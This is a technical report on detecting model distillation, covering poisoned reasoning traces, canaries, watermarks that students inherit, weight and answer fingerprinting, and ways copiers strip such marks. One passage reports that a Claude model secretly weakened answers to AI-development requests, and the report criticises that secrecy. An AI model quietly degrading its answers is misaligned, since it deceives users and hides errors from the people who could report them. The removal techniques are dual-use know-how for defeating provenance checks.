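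With the best instructions, students scored below 20% on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH. Their scores were up to 61.3% lower than those of students trained on the original traces. Scores fell more for stronger students, perhaps because they learned the corrupted reasoning more thoroughly. The researchers also altered the tokens mathematically to make them harder to learn, but this worked less well.

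The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. Ma and colleagues explain that the model that rewrote its traces corrected some of its mistakes. That model, gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion weights, while the teacher had 7 billion. The developer of a leading model has no better model to correct its answers, so it would be unlikely to see the same gain. It would also have to pay to generate every trace twice, and customers would wait longer.

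Accuracy also measures only the final answer. Someone learning mathematics or an engineer checking whether to trust a result reads the reasoning too, and a trace bad enough to ruin a student model may well mislead them.

The researchers tested whether a distiller could repair the traces. Rewording them with Parrot, a 2021 paraphrasing program, made the students even worse, as did a training method that gives more weight to the most informative steps. But a well-funded distiller has better options than Parrot. It could discard the traces and have its own strong model write new ones that lead to the same correct answers, though it would then be paying to generate much of the reasoning it had hoped to copy.

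### Traces that carry a canary

Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to make students traceable. The rewriting model included a secret statement of the form "trigger = target" in 10% of the traces. The tester later asks a suspect model about the trigger and checks whether it gives the target. This resembles a planted fingerprint, except that the trigger and its answer are both in the text the distiller collects. A planted fingerprint seldom passes to a student because the distiller never sends the secret question.

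The researchers ran 100 trials on each of three students, with either 5 or 20 questions per trial.

| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 questions | False alarms with 5 and 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% and 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% and 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% and 0% |

Finding no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, though the paper describes the rate as essentially zero. More importantly, each set of trials repeated questions to the same undistilled model instead of testing many unrelated models, some of which might give the target answer for other reasons. A developer could lower the risk of such false alarms by choosing the trigger and target at random and using several pairs.

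The canary survived three attempts to remove it. Rewording the traces made it easier to detect. Deleting the three tokens on either side of every equals sign did not remove it, and left students much worse at math because the deletions also destroyed the calculations. In history answers, where equals signs are rare, a distiller could make the same deletions with little harm to the student, so the canary would have to take another form there. The third method, designed to remove key-based watermarks, failed because it looks for a general bias in word choice, which this canary does not create.

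Unlike poor reasoning, a canary in 10% of traces leaves the rest of the text usable. The teacher scored 91.0% on GSM8K with the canaries and 88.8% without them. Honest customers would still find an irrelevant equation in one out of ten traces.

### Altering answers in secret

A developer can alter answers only for accounts it suspects of distillation, which leaves most customers unaffected. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended this in September 2026 as one of three immediate steps for US companies, advising them to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts so that distillers gain less from them. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the suggested alterations include shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, and changes of style. The company would not tell the suspected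 customer, but would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators.

The suggested changes differ greatly in how much they harm customers. Giving a different correct derivation does almost no harm, although it is unclear how much it would hinder a student model. Shallower reasoning is likely to hurt both customers and student models, because models reason at length partly to avoid mistakes.

How sure the company must be before it alters an answer also matters. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts, while *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the advice as applying to "high-confidence" malicious requests. A classifier's flag alone would not meet the higher standard. If distillation had become rare and the service in the earlier example altered every flagged answer, about ten of every eleven altered answers would go to honest customers.

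The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* makes the same objection, that every false positive gives an ordinary customer worse answers with no way of knowing it. The article also reports that Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six accused companies replied to the outlet's questions.

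Altered answers may stay hidden from ordinary customers for longer than from distillers. The agencies argue for secrecy because a distiller who learns of the alteration will move to another account or model. But they also report that Chinese companies have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". Suppose an alteration lowers the share of correct answers from 90% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of noticing, a distiller would need to send about 700 problems with known answers through the suspect account and the same number through an account it trusts. That is easy for a company collecting millions of answers. A customer who asks 20 questions a day, without knowing the answers in advance, would probably never notice.

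Secretly worsening answers also deprives the developer of a way to find its mistakes. When Anthropic blocks a request openly, as its October defenses do, the customer may lose money but can complain, change the prompt or use another company's model. If the answers get worse without notice, the customer may blame the model in general or, worse, rely on the bad answers. The developer receives no complaints from customers it wrongly suspected and may conclude that it has made no such mistakes.

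Anthropic has already been criticized for hidden changes to a model's answers. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to a paragraph in the 319-page safety document for Claude Fable 5, the model would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems for training large models. Requests about cybersecurity and biology were openly sent to a less powerful model. Researchers and developers objected within hours, arguing that a tool should either do what a user asks or openly refuse. Anthropic estimated that the hidden weakening affected about 0.03% of traffic. About a day later, it apologized and said it would visibly send the AI development requests to another model too, Claude Opus 4.8.

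The objection was more to the secrecy than to the number of people affected. Once customers know that a company sometimes secretly weakens answers, anyone who gets a poor one may wonder whether it was deliberate. SecureWorld notes that the agencies' public advice has the same effect on honest customers who use the service heavily.

Proxy networks mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so a company that altered every answer on a proxy account would also affect those customers. These customers may have broken the rules by using a reseller, or may not know they are using one, but they are not training a rival model. The company could reduce this harm by altering only its answers to requests that match a campaign's template.

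Secretly altering an answer is easiest to justify when the answer stays correct and the change only makes copies traceable. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation then loses nothing, because the reworded explanation is just as good. Deliberately wrong or shallow answers are much harder to justify, especially in medicine, engineering or security, where they may harm people who have never used the model.

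In 2010, Google planted false results only for queries that almost nobody would type, and built in a failsafe to remove the planted page if a query became even mildly popular. An AI developer could take the same precaution by restricting invented facts to requests that only a distiller's template produces, and withdrawing them as soon as anyone else makes those requests.

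## Watermarks that a distilled model inherits

A copier who finds a canary can delete the answers that contain it. A watermark is harder to remove because it slightly changes the choice of words throughout the text. Developers designed watermarks to recognize AI-written text, but a student model trained on watermarked answers also picks up some of this bias in word choice, and the teacher's developer can look for it in a suspect model.

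### How a green-list watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green and red lists that most later papers build on or use for comparison. A random-number generator seeded with a secret key and the preceding token (or the last few) splits the vocabulary into the two lists, so the same key and tokens always produce the same split. The software then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for each green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ.

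Suppose the next word could be "quick" or "fast", each with a probability of 50%. If "quick" is green and "fast" is red, δ = 2 multiplies the odds of "quick" by about 7.4, so its probability rises to 88%. After other words the colors may be swapped, so a reader without the key sees no consistent preference. The watermark has little effect where the model has only one sensible choice. If "Obama" has a 99.9% chance after "Barack" and is red, its chance falls only to about 99.3%. Code, quotations and arithmetic therefore carry a weaker watermark than ordinary prose.

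To check a text, a tester with the key recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The score z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the count expected by chance. In one example from the paper, 28 of the 36 tokens are green, compared with 9 expected by chance. This gives a z of more than 7, and the probability of an unwatermarked text containing at least that many green tokens is about 6 in 100 trillion.

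The tester needs the key but not the model. Giving the key to an outside examiner is risky, because anyone who has it can also remove or forge the watermark. *VOW* (2026) proposes a cryptographic protocol that lets an outsider check a text without receiving the key.

### Why a student learns only part of the bias

If the teacher favors certain words after "the train was", a student trained on its answers learns to favor them too. But each combination of preceding tokens has its own unrelated green list, so the student does not learn the lists for combinations missing from its training data. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that the resulting bias in the student's text is too weak for the ordinary watermark test to detect reliably.

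The more preceding tokens a watermark uses to choose its green list, the less of the watermark a student inherits, because there are more possible combinations of tokens and each occurs less often. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a student on 200,000 watermarked questions and answers and tested a million tokens of its text at a time. When the green list depended on one preceding token, the p-value was far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With two preceding tokens it was about 10⁻²³, and with three it was 0.14, which is no evidence of a watermark. Combinations with a frequency below about 1 in 20,000 in the training data left almost no trace.

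An invented example shows how much the bias is diluted. Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance, and a student chooses green tokens 60% of the time after the combinations it learned well. If those combinations precede 5% of its tokens, 50.5% of its tokens are green overall. By the cautious formula from the first section, a tester who counts every token needs about 138,000 tokens to reach a p-value of 0.001. A tester who counts only the tokens after the learned combinations needs about 345, which would take about 6,900 tokens of the student's text to collect.

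### Testing a student whose training data is secret

A tester rarely knows which combinations a suspect learned, because only the suspect's maker has seen its training data. Sander and colleagues therefore have the teacher generate new watermarked text similar to what the maker probably collected, such as English dialogues. Combinations that are common in this text were probably common in the training data too.

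If the tester has the suspect model's weights, it can feed this new text through the model, record the model's top prediction at each position, and count how many of these predictions are green. Without the weights, the tester can only prompt the suspect model and score its answers, counting only the tokens that follow the common combinations.

Either way, the tester must count each combination and its next token only once. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a biography that repeats the name 50 times would otherwise appear heavily watermarked. The tester must also skip combinations that already appear in the text given to the suspect model. That text is full of green tokens, and a model that never trained on watermarked output may still copy them.

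To test the method, Sander and colleagues trained Llama students on about 14 million tokens of instructions and answers. With access to the students' weights, they got a p-value of about 10⁻⁵ or less even when only 5% of this data was watermarked.

The evidence was much stronger when the tester had some of the actual training text. In the hardest of these tests, only 0.1% of the tester's text had been in the student's training data, and the p-value was around 10⁻⁶. When the share was 10%, the p-value fell below 10⁻³⁰. A developer that can trace a campaign to particular accounts and has kept the answers it sent them can therefore get much better evidence from the same student.

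### Favoring words that a student will absorb

A green-list watermark raises the score of every green token equally, including tokens that a student would rarely use. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and colleagues favor the green tokens that a student is most likely to learn. They test a suspect model with the same conservative formula, p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

The tester gives the suspect n contexts with different endings, so that their green lists are independent. If 25% of tokens are green by chance and the suspect produces a green one in 27% of 10,000 contexts, the formula puts p at no more than exp(−8), or about 0.0003. (The paper's own experiments make half the vocabulary green.) The z formula would give about 2 in a million for the same result. If the tester has the suspect's weights, they can replace g, the observed fraction of green tokens, with the average probability that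 the suspect assigns to green tokens, which removes the randomness of drawing one token per context.

To choose the words, the developer uses a small proxy model in place of the unknown student, as in antidistillation sampling. For each possible next token, the software calculates

Δ = q × (c − L)

where q is the proxy's probability for the token, c is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red, and L is the total probability that the proxy gives to green tokens. It multiplies Δ by a strength setting and adds the result to the teacher's score for the token.

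Suppose the proxy gives 40% to "quick" and 0.1% to "fleet", which are both green, and 50% to "fast". "Fast" and all the remaining words are red. L is then 0.401, so Δ is about 0.24 for "quick", 0.0006 for "fleet" and −0.20 for "fast". Δ approximates how much training on a token would raise the proxy's overall preference for green tokens, and it is highest for green words to which the proxy already gives a high probability. An ordinary green-list watermark would raise "fleet" as much as "quick", which produces odd sentences and teaches the student little.

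On the GSM8K math problems, the method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 when both watermarks left the teacher equally accurate. Xu and colleagues also tested 100 students trained on answers with each watermark, using only the students' text. The new method detected 55% of its students and the green-list watermark detected 24%. Neither flagged any of 100 students trained on unwatermarked answers. The proxy was a Qwen model and these students were Llama models, so the method does not depend on guessing the student's design.

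However, with the watermark that achieved the 55%, the teacher solved only 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting. Xu and colleagues expect developers to apply it only to requests they suspect are for distillation, which means secretly giving some customers worse answers. The student may then learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and the evidence weakens as the marked share falls. The test was also easier than a real one, because it used new answers to the same math problems that the student had trained on. A developer that did not know the copier's prompts would have to guess them.

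### Changing only the source of randomness

Another family of watermarks avoids this loss of accuracy by leaving the model's probabilities unchanged. A chatbot already uses random numbers to choose between plausible words, and these watermarks calculate the numbers from a secret key instead. In the simplest version, called Gumbel-max, the key and the preceding tokens give every candidate token a number R between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest value of

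R^(1/p)

where p is the model's probability for that token. If one token has p = 0.6 and R = 0.5, and another has p = 0.4 and R = 0.7, the values are about 0.31 and 0.41, and the second token wins. Over many random values of R, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. A tester with the key can still see that the chosen tokens had unusually high values of R.

One drawback is that the same prompt always produces the same answer. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a watermark from Meta, solves this by switching at random between two keys, using the second for about 10% of the tokens. A tester scores the text under both keys and combines the scores. People who compared 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages had no clear preference in 79% of cases, preferred the watermarked answer in 643 and preferred the unwatermarked one in 620. Scores on coding tests fell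 by about two points, mostly because of small omissions such as a missing import line, though different random seeds caused differences of similar size.

TextSeal's watermark also passed to a student model. A test for the watermark in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 2,350 watermarked math solutions gave a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. However, the test used the student's weights and the exact solutions it had trained on, and a developer investigating a rival usually has neither.

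### Comparing the true key with decoy keys

Several of the same researchers then developed a test that needs only the suspect's answers. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) first trained copies of one model on either watermarked or unwatermarked math solutions from the same teacher. Both kinds of training changed the weights in much the same way, because both taught the model math, but the watermarked solutions added a small extra change that depended on the key. Shifting the weights slightly against this extra change made the watermark undetectable, while much larger shifts along the math-related change did not. They call the region of weights where the watermark remains detectable a basin.

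An outsider cannot see a suspect's weights, but can estimate which way its answers would push another model's weights. The test works as follows:

1. The tester collects the suspect's answers to 1,900 math problems, about a million tokens in all.
2. The teacher answers 512 other problems under the true key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that the developer has never used for customers.
3. For each set of answers, the tester calculates how the weights of a small probe model would have to change to make those answers more likely. This gives one direction for the suspect and one for each key.
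4. The tester removes the 100 directions that account for most of the variation among 43 ordinary models, because these reflect the subject and style of the answers rather than the key.
5. It measures how closely the suspect's remaining direction matches that of each key, and ranks the keys.

The p-value comes from the rank of the true key:

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / (number of decoys + 1)

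The p-value is 1/1,000 if none of the 999 decoys matches as well as the true key, and 5/1,000 if four do. As in the exposure test for canaries, the true key is equally likely to have any rank when the model was not distilled from the developer's, because the developer drew all the keys the same way. To get a p-value below 1/1,000, the developer must prepare more decoys.

Chang and colleagues distilled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, watermarked with TextSeal, into 24 kinds of student model. They trained 1,200 students for each watermark context length and compared their test with Sander and colleagues' 2024 method for suspect models whose weights are secret.

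| Preceding tokens used by the watermark | False-positive rate | Detected by comparing keys | Detected by the 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 86% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 1% | 78% | 29% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 1% | 65% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 45% | 1.3% |

The new test does better because it doesn't require the suspect to repeat exact combinations of words from its training data. Most of the students it missed had barely learned the math, and the researchers conclude that a copier can escape detection only by giving up the skill it wanted to copy. But in their own results, students based on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of the GSM8K problems, and the test caught only 24% of those students at the 0.1% rate with a three-token context. The older method was also far better on one model, Gemma-2-2B, where it caught 88% of students with a one-token context and the new test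 caught 7%.

The tester also has to guess which skill the copier wanted to copy. With a three-token watermark, Chang and colleagues detected none of the math students at the 0.1% rate when they tested them on coding problems or ordinary conversation. The test caught 45% on the competition-style math problems that the students had trained on, but only 1% on the easier GSM8K problems. Even the 45% is lower than the 80% or more caught in comparable tests where the tester knew the system prompt from the copier's training data. A negative result is therefore weak evidence about subjects that the tester did not try.

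The false-positive rate is an average over all possible keys, but a company normally uses one key for a long time. At a nominal rate of 5%, the typical key flagged 4.3% of the results from ordinary models, but one key in ten flagged about 10% or more, and the worst flagged about 25%. With so few ordinary models, chance alone would put the worst key's rate at about 13.5%. A developer can check for this problem by testing its key on unrelated models before accusing anyone.

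Preparing the 1,000 keys took about 450 hours on one data-center graphics chip. Checking each suspect model then took only about 1.6 hours, plus the cost of its answers, so a developer could check every competing model it can buy access to.

### How a copier can remove the watermark

A copier can detect a green-list watermark through queries alone, even when the developer switches among three keys, using a test described in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024). The copier can then have another model paraphrase all the answers before training on them.

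Pan and colleagues compared ordinary paraphrasing with two methods that first estimate which words the watermark favors. For each common combination of preceding tokens, they averaged the student's predictions over many passages, both before and after training on the watermarked answers. What the student learned about a subject varies between passages and mostly cancels out in the average, but the watermark's bias remains because it depends only on the last few tokens. The copier can do this without the key, the teacher's weights, or knowledge of which watermark the teacher uses.

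A copier can use the estimate in two ways. Targeted paraphrasing rewrites the training data while steering away from the favored words. Neutralization trains the student on the original answers, then lowers the scores of the favored words as the student generates text. The table shows the results for a Llama student and a green-list watermark that depends on one preceding token. MT-Bench scores open-ended answers out of 10, and the student scored 2.64 before distillation.

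| Removal method | p-value on 30,000 tokens | MT-Bench score | Average preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 | None |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 | 31.8 hours |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 0.74 | 2.94 | 37.1 hours |
| Neutralization | 0.012 | 4.02 | 3.6 hours |

Neutralization looks best for the copier because it keeps the student's full ability. Pan and colleagues call the removal thorough, but their figures suggest that some of the watermark remains. The p-value fell from 0.10 at 10,000 tokens to 0.03 at 20,000 and 0.012 at 30,000, while for a student without a watermark it stayed above 0.3. If the same faint bias continued, the p-value would fall to about 0.00002 at 100,000 tokens, an amount of text a tester can easily buy. But when the watermark used two preceding tokens, even ordinary paraphrasing left no detectable watermark in a million tokens.

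A copier can weaken the watermark without knowing it exists, for example by sampling at a low temperature, which leaves fewer random choices for the watermark to influence. APIs often let users set the temperature. In the tests in *Watermark Basins* with a three-token context and a 1% false-positive rate, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced detection from 99% of students to 51%. With the 2024 method, detection fell from 9% to 2%.

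Mixing in other data also helps a distiller avoid detection. Under the same conditions, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training solutions carried the watermark, and caught more than 90% of students once the share reached 75%. Training with less compute had a similar effect. The main experiments used a large version of LoRA, and the detection rate dropped to 16% with a much smaller one.

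Training a student on several watermarked teachers can hide all of their watermarks. Pan and colleagues trained a student on 100,000 answers from each of two teachers with opposite green lists, and the detection p-value rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 0.28. Companies would not choose opposite keys, but watermarks with random keys also became harder to detect as the number of teachers grew, while the student's quality stayed about the same.

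Further training on unwatermarked data weakened the watermark most in the *Watermark Basins* tests. After students trained on general reasoning examples, the detection test flagged 1% to 2% of them, about the same as its 1% false-positive rate on innocent models. Their math scores improved slightly. Storing the weights in 8 bits or deleting the least important 10% of them barely weakened the watermark, and the same was true of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Harsher compression did weaken it, but also ruined the students' math.

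### What the weights still reveal

A tester with access to the student's weights can still detect the watermark after several of these measures. After the continued training that hid the watermark from the black-box test, a white-box test still detected 82% to 97% of the students at the same false-positive rate. Chang and colleagues also found that when the training data was paraphrased, they could no longer read the bias in the student's text but could still recover it from the weights. In the continued-training tests, they gave the white-box tester the copier's exact training data, so a real investigation would probably detect fewer students.

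A small watermarked share is also less of an obstacle, since Sander and colleagues needed only 5% when they had the weights. Neutralization should also fail against a tester who has the weights. It corrects the student's scores as the student generates text but leaves the learned bias in the weights, so running the model without the correction would reveal the bias again. Pan and colleagues did not test this.

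A copier that publishes its model's weights therefore takes a greater risk than one that sells only API access. A developer could not run the stronger test on an API-only rival's model without a court order or the rival's consent.

### Watermarks in commercial models

Chang and colleagues note that Claude models released from August 2026 watermark their text. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic says it added the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, which since August 2 has required AI providers serving the European market to mark generated content. The announcement does not mention distillation. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region.

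Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and Google uses in Gemini. SynthID-Text draws several candidate words from the model's normal probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, in which the key and the preceding words determine which word wins each match. Anthropic says that its version uses "a few words that come before" each choice, which may be too many for the older tests. Pan and colleagues found no trace of SynthID-Text in a million tokens of a student's text when the watermark used two preceding tokens. When it used three, the decoy-key test flagged 78% of 50 students at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and the 2024 method flagged 4%.

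Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that now carry the watermark, including several released before August, and says the watermark also covers the API and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On six older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature or similar settings. Someone copying Claude could exploit this by changing those settings, but they would be collecting answers from a weaker model.

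Anthropic offers its detector only to selected organizations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, but plans to widen access. Restricted access helps with tracing copies, because a copier with a detector could check whether its paraphrasing had removed the watermark.

Other companies are adding watermarks for the same legal reason. *Claude AI Watermark* (Lawson, 2026) lists Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the roughly 190 organizations that signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. Signing the code does not show which watermark a company uses or whether a student would inherit it. If most developers watermark their text, a student trained on answers from several of them will receive several weak biases instead of one strong one.

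A watermark that serves the EU's purpose is not ideal for detecting distillation. It doesn't identify the customer, so finding it in a student would not show which account supplied the answers. Like a canary, it can also reach innocent companies through text that honest customers publish on the web. As Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out, even a press release that a person drafted may carry the mark after Claude cleans it up or translates it. A small amount of such text is unlikely to trigger the decoy-key test, which detected nothing at a share of 10%, but the more sensitive tests on weights could detect it.

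Anthropic also says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, because a program often has to be exact. Coding was a main target of the campaigns it disclosed in February, so the watermark is probably weakest in some of the material that copiers want most. The watermark came too late for the campaigns that Anthropic dated to March through July 2026, so student models trained on answers from those campaigns probably inherited nothing that Anthropic's key could detect.

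## Comparing models when no mark was planted

A developer that planted no fingerprint, canary or watermark in time can still compare a suspect model's natural fingerprints with those of its own model. The comparison is most reliable when the suspect's weights are public, as they are for the nearly three million model repositories on Hugging Face. More than 60% of the models there have no parent listed, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for finding a model's parent from its weights.

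### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they share a design. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, turned this into a test. They write all of a model's weights as one long list and compare two such lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

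The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Ten descendants of Meta's LLaMA-7B scored at least 0.995 against it. Four models that share its design but were trained separately, including Meta's own Llama 2, scored at most 0.015.

A copier cannot easily train away the similarity between the copied weights and the originals. When Zeng and colleagues penalized similarity during fine-tuning, the model's average benchmark score fell from 62.5 to 40.3 by the time the similarity was down to 0.97. But a copier can lower the similarity by reordering the weights. The units inside a layer have no fixed order, so swapping two of them along with their connections changes the order of the weights without changing the model's answers.

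HuRef therefore also compares products of neighboring weight tables. If a copier doubles every number in one table and halves every number in the next, the products stay the same (3 × 4 = 6 × 2). On this measure, LLaMA-7B's descendants scored at least 0.91 and unrelated models scored at most about 0.03.

In 2024, *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* used average distances between Llama 2 and other models to argue that comparing weights directly was not feasible. HuRef measures direction instead of distance, which separates related from unrelated models far better. *Instructional Fingerprinting* also objected that a copier may not publish the weights, and that objection still holds.

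### Comparing internal representations

An investigator with the weights can also run the model and compare the numbers it computes while reading a text, called its internal representations. The method of Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, works like this:

1. Give both models the same 200 questions and record the numbers at one layer. For Llama-2-7b, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers per question.
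2. For each pair of questions, multiply the model's two lists entry by entry and add up the results. This produces a 200 × 200 table for each model, showing which questions have similar representations.
3. Adjust each table so that every row and column averages zero.
4. Compare the two tables, A and B, cell by cell:

similarity = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

If questions about vaccines and vitamins produce similar numbers inside the original model, and a question about Roman law produces very different ones, the same will probably be true of a copy. The method compares this pattern across questions and never matches individual units, so it should still work if someone has reordered the copy's units or removed half of them. At the 18th layer, models derived from Llama-2-7b scored about 0.997 for similarity to it, and unrelated models scored about 0.22.

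The table shows how the three measures held up in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Except for the merge, every suspect model descends from Llama-2-7b.

| Suspect model | Weights | Products of weights | Representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (370 million tokens of further training) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| WizardMath (1.8 billion tokens) | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Code Llama (500 billion tokens) | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
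| Llemma (700 billion tokens) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Sheared-LLaMA (pruned to 1.3 billion weights, then retrained) | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| EvoLLM-JP, against each of the three models merged into it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Llama-2-7b with its units reordered | 0.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

Some of the low scores may come from the way the test lined up the weights. WizardMath's products barely changed, so its weights probably didn't change much either. But even one extra token in the vocabulary could shift every later entry in the list of weights. Reordering shouldn't affect the products, and on Mistral and Qwen models it hardly did, so the 0.19 for Llama 2 is hard to explain.

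Huang and colleagues got weaker results from REEF when they tested it on models that handle both images and text and had been modified by fine-tuning, merging, pruning or quantization. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated models, REEF caught 68% of the modified ones, HuRef caught 86%, and the team's own method, AttnPrint, caught 96%. AttnPrint measures how strongly each word of a question draws on each part of the image, smooths out the fine detail, and compares the averages layer by layer.

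AttnPrint also did better on models from different makers that share a language model or use very similar ones. HuRef gave five such pairs similarities of 0.71 to 0.98, compared with 0.22 to 0.65 for AttnPrint. The language parts of these models are related, so HuRef's high scores are not exactly mistakes, but it would be a mistake to cite them as proof that one company had copied the other's whole model.

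### False matches and mixed parentage

The published false-positive rates for weight comparison are very low. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool combines four features of the weights, one of which also came up in a 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu model. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file. It reports a parent only if the probability is at least 90%, and treats anything between 50% and 90% as suggestive but not conclusive. In the main test, it found the right parent for all 13 models, including Code Llama. It made no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs, where the highest probability was 66%.

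*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) uses a matching algorithm to undo any reordering of the weights before comparing them, and made no errors on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. As with the canary trials, finding no errors in about 100 cases is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 3%. Bin Adil and Aamir's pairs also reuse the same few models, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would.

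Weights can even reveal the recipe of a merged model. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so the investigator can look for the shares α that best fit

merged weights ≈ α₁ × parent 1 + α₂ × parent 2 + …

with the shares adding up to 1. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the calculation gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It can only divide the model among the candidates that the investigator supplies, however. In another test, Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent off the list, and the calculation assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent.

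A harder case is a rival that trains its own model from scratch with the same design and data. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that a model's random starting weights make it favor certain tokens before any training, and that these preferences, which the paper calls SeedPrints, stay detectable throughout training. SeedPrints could help clear such a rival of copying, because its model would have started from different random weights.

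### Comparing answers

An investigator with black-box access can test whether two models agree more often than unrelated models do. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the investigator sends many varied prompts to the suspect, the supposed parent and several unrelated control models, then checks whether the suspect's output is closer to the parent's than to that of any control.

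Suppose the suspect is tested on 1,000 prompts. On 130 of them, its next word matches the parent's but not that of a particular control, and on 60 it matches the control's but not the parent's. If the suspect were equally close to both, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a million tests.

That tiny p-value shows only that the suspect is closer to the accuser's model than to the control, which could have causes other than copying. Suppose the suspect is innocent and there are ten controls. If nothing else distinguishes the accuser's model from the controls, it has a 1 in 11 chance of being the closest to the suspect. More prompts make the difference more certain but do not change this chance. The investigator needs controls that resemble the accuser's model in training data and purpose, and should look for a gap much larger than those between the controls.

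Yang and colleagues' method compares probabilities, but it works even if the suspect's API reveals none. The investigator collects the suspect's answers to about 20 problems. The developer's own model and three public reference models then each calculate how likely they would have been to write each token in those answers. At "multiply" in "so we multiply both sides by 4", the developer's model might give 70% and the reference models 20%. A small neural network, trained on answers from the known models, condenses these probabilities and measures which model the suspect most resembles.

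Across six original models, the method classified between 82% and 96% of suspect models correctly. At a 3% false-positive rate, it caught all the derivatives of one Qwen model but only 54% of Llama 3.1's derivatives. Fine-tuning weakened the match, and merging weakened it more. Yang and colleagues recommend the method as "supporting technical evidence rather than definitive proof".

These tests also assume that the host does nothing to defeat them. *Stemma* (2026), which describes another black-box test, explicitly assumes that the suspect's interface does not detect, filter or alter the test questions.

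### Classifiers that always name someone

Models also have recognizable writing styles. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024), a simple classifier based on short sequences of words scored 0.936 out of 1 for ChatGPT and 0.920 for Claude on one dataset. Models in the same family tend to write alike, and fine-tuning can change a model's style. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) found that models trained on exactly the same data could still be told apart by their text, even when only the random seed differed.

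Most such classifiers choose from a fixed list of models, as Nasery, Contente and colleagues point out. A typical classifier gives each model on the list a score s and turns the scores into percentages:

share = exp(s) / sum of exp(s) over the list

If a text scores 2 for ChatGPT, 1 for Claude and 0.5 for Gemini, the shares are 63%, 23% and 14%. If another text came from an unlisted model that resembles none of the three, and each score were 10 points lower, the shares would be the same, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. A share of 63% for ChatGPT therefore means that the text is more like ChatGPT's than like the other two models', but it may not be much like ChatGPT's.

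A classifier can avoid this if it can return "none of these", using a threshold that its makers have tested on models missing from the list. Yang and colleagues multiply the suspect's share by its actual similarity to the developer's model, so a suspect that resembles nothing on the list gets a low score.

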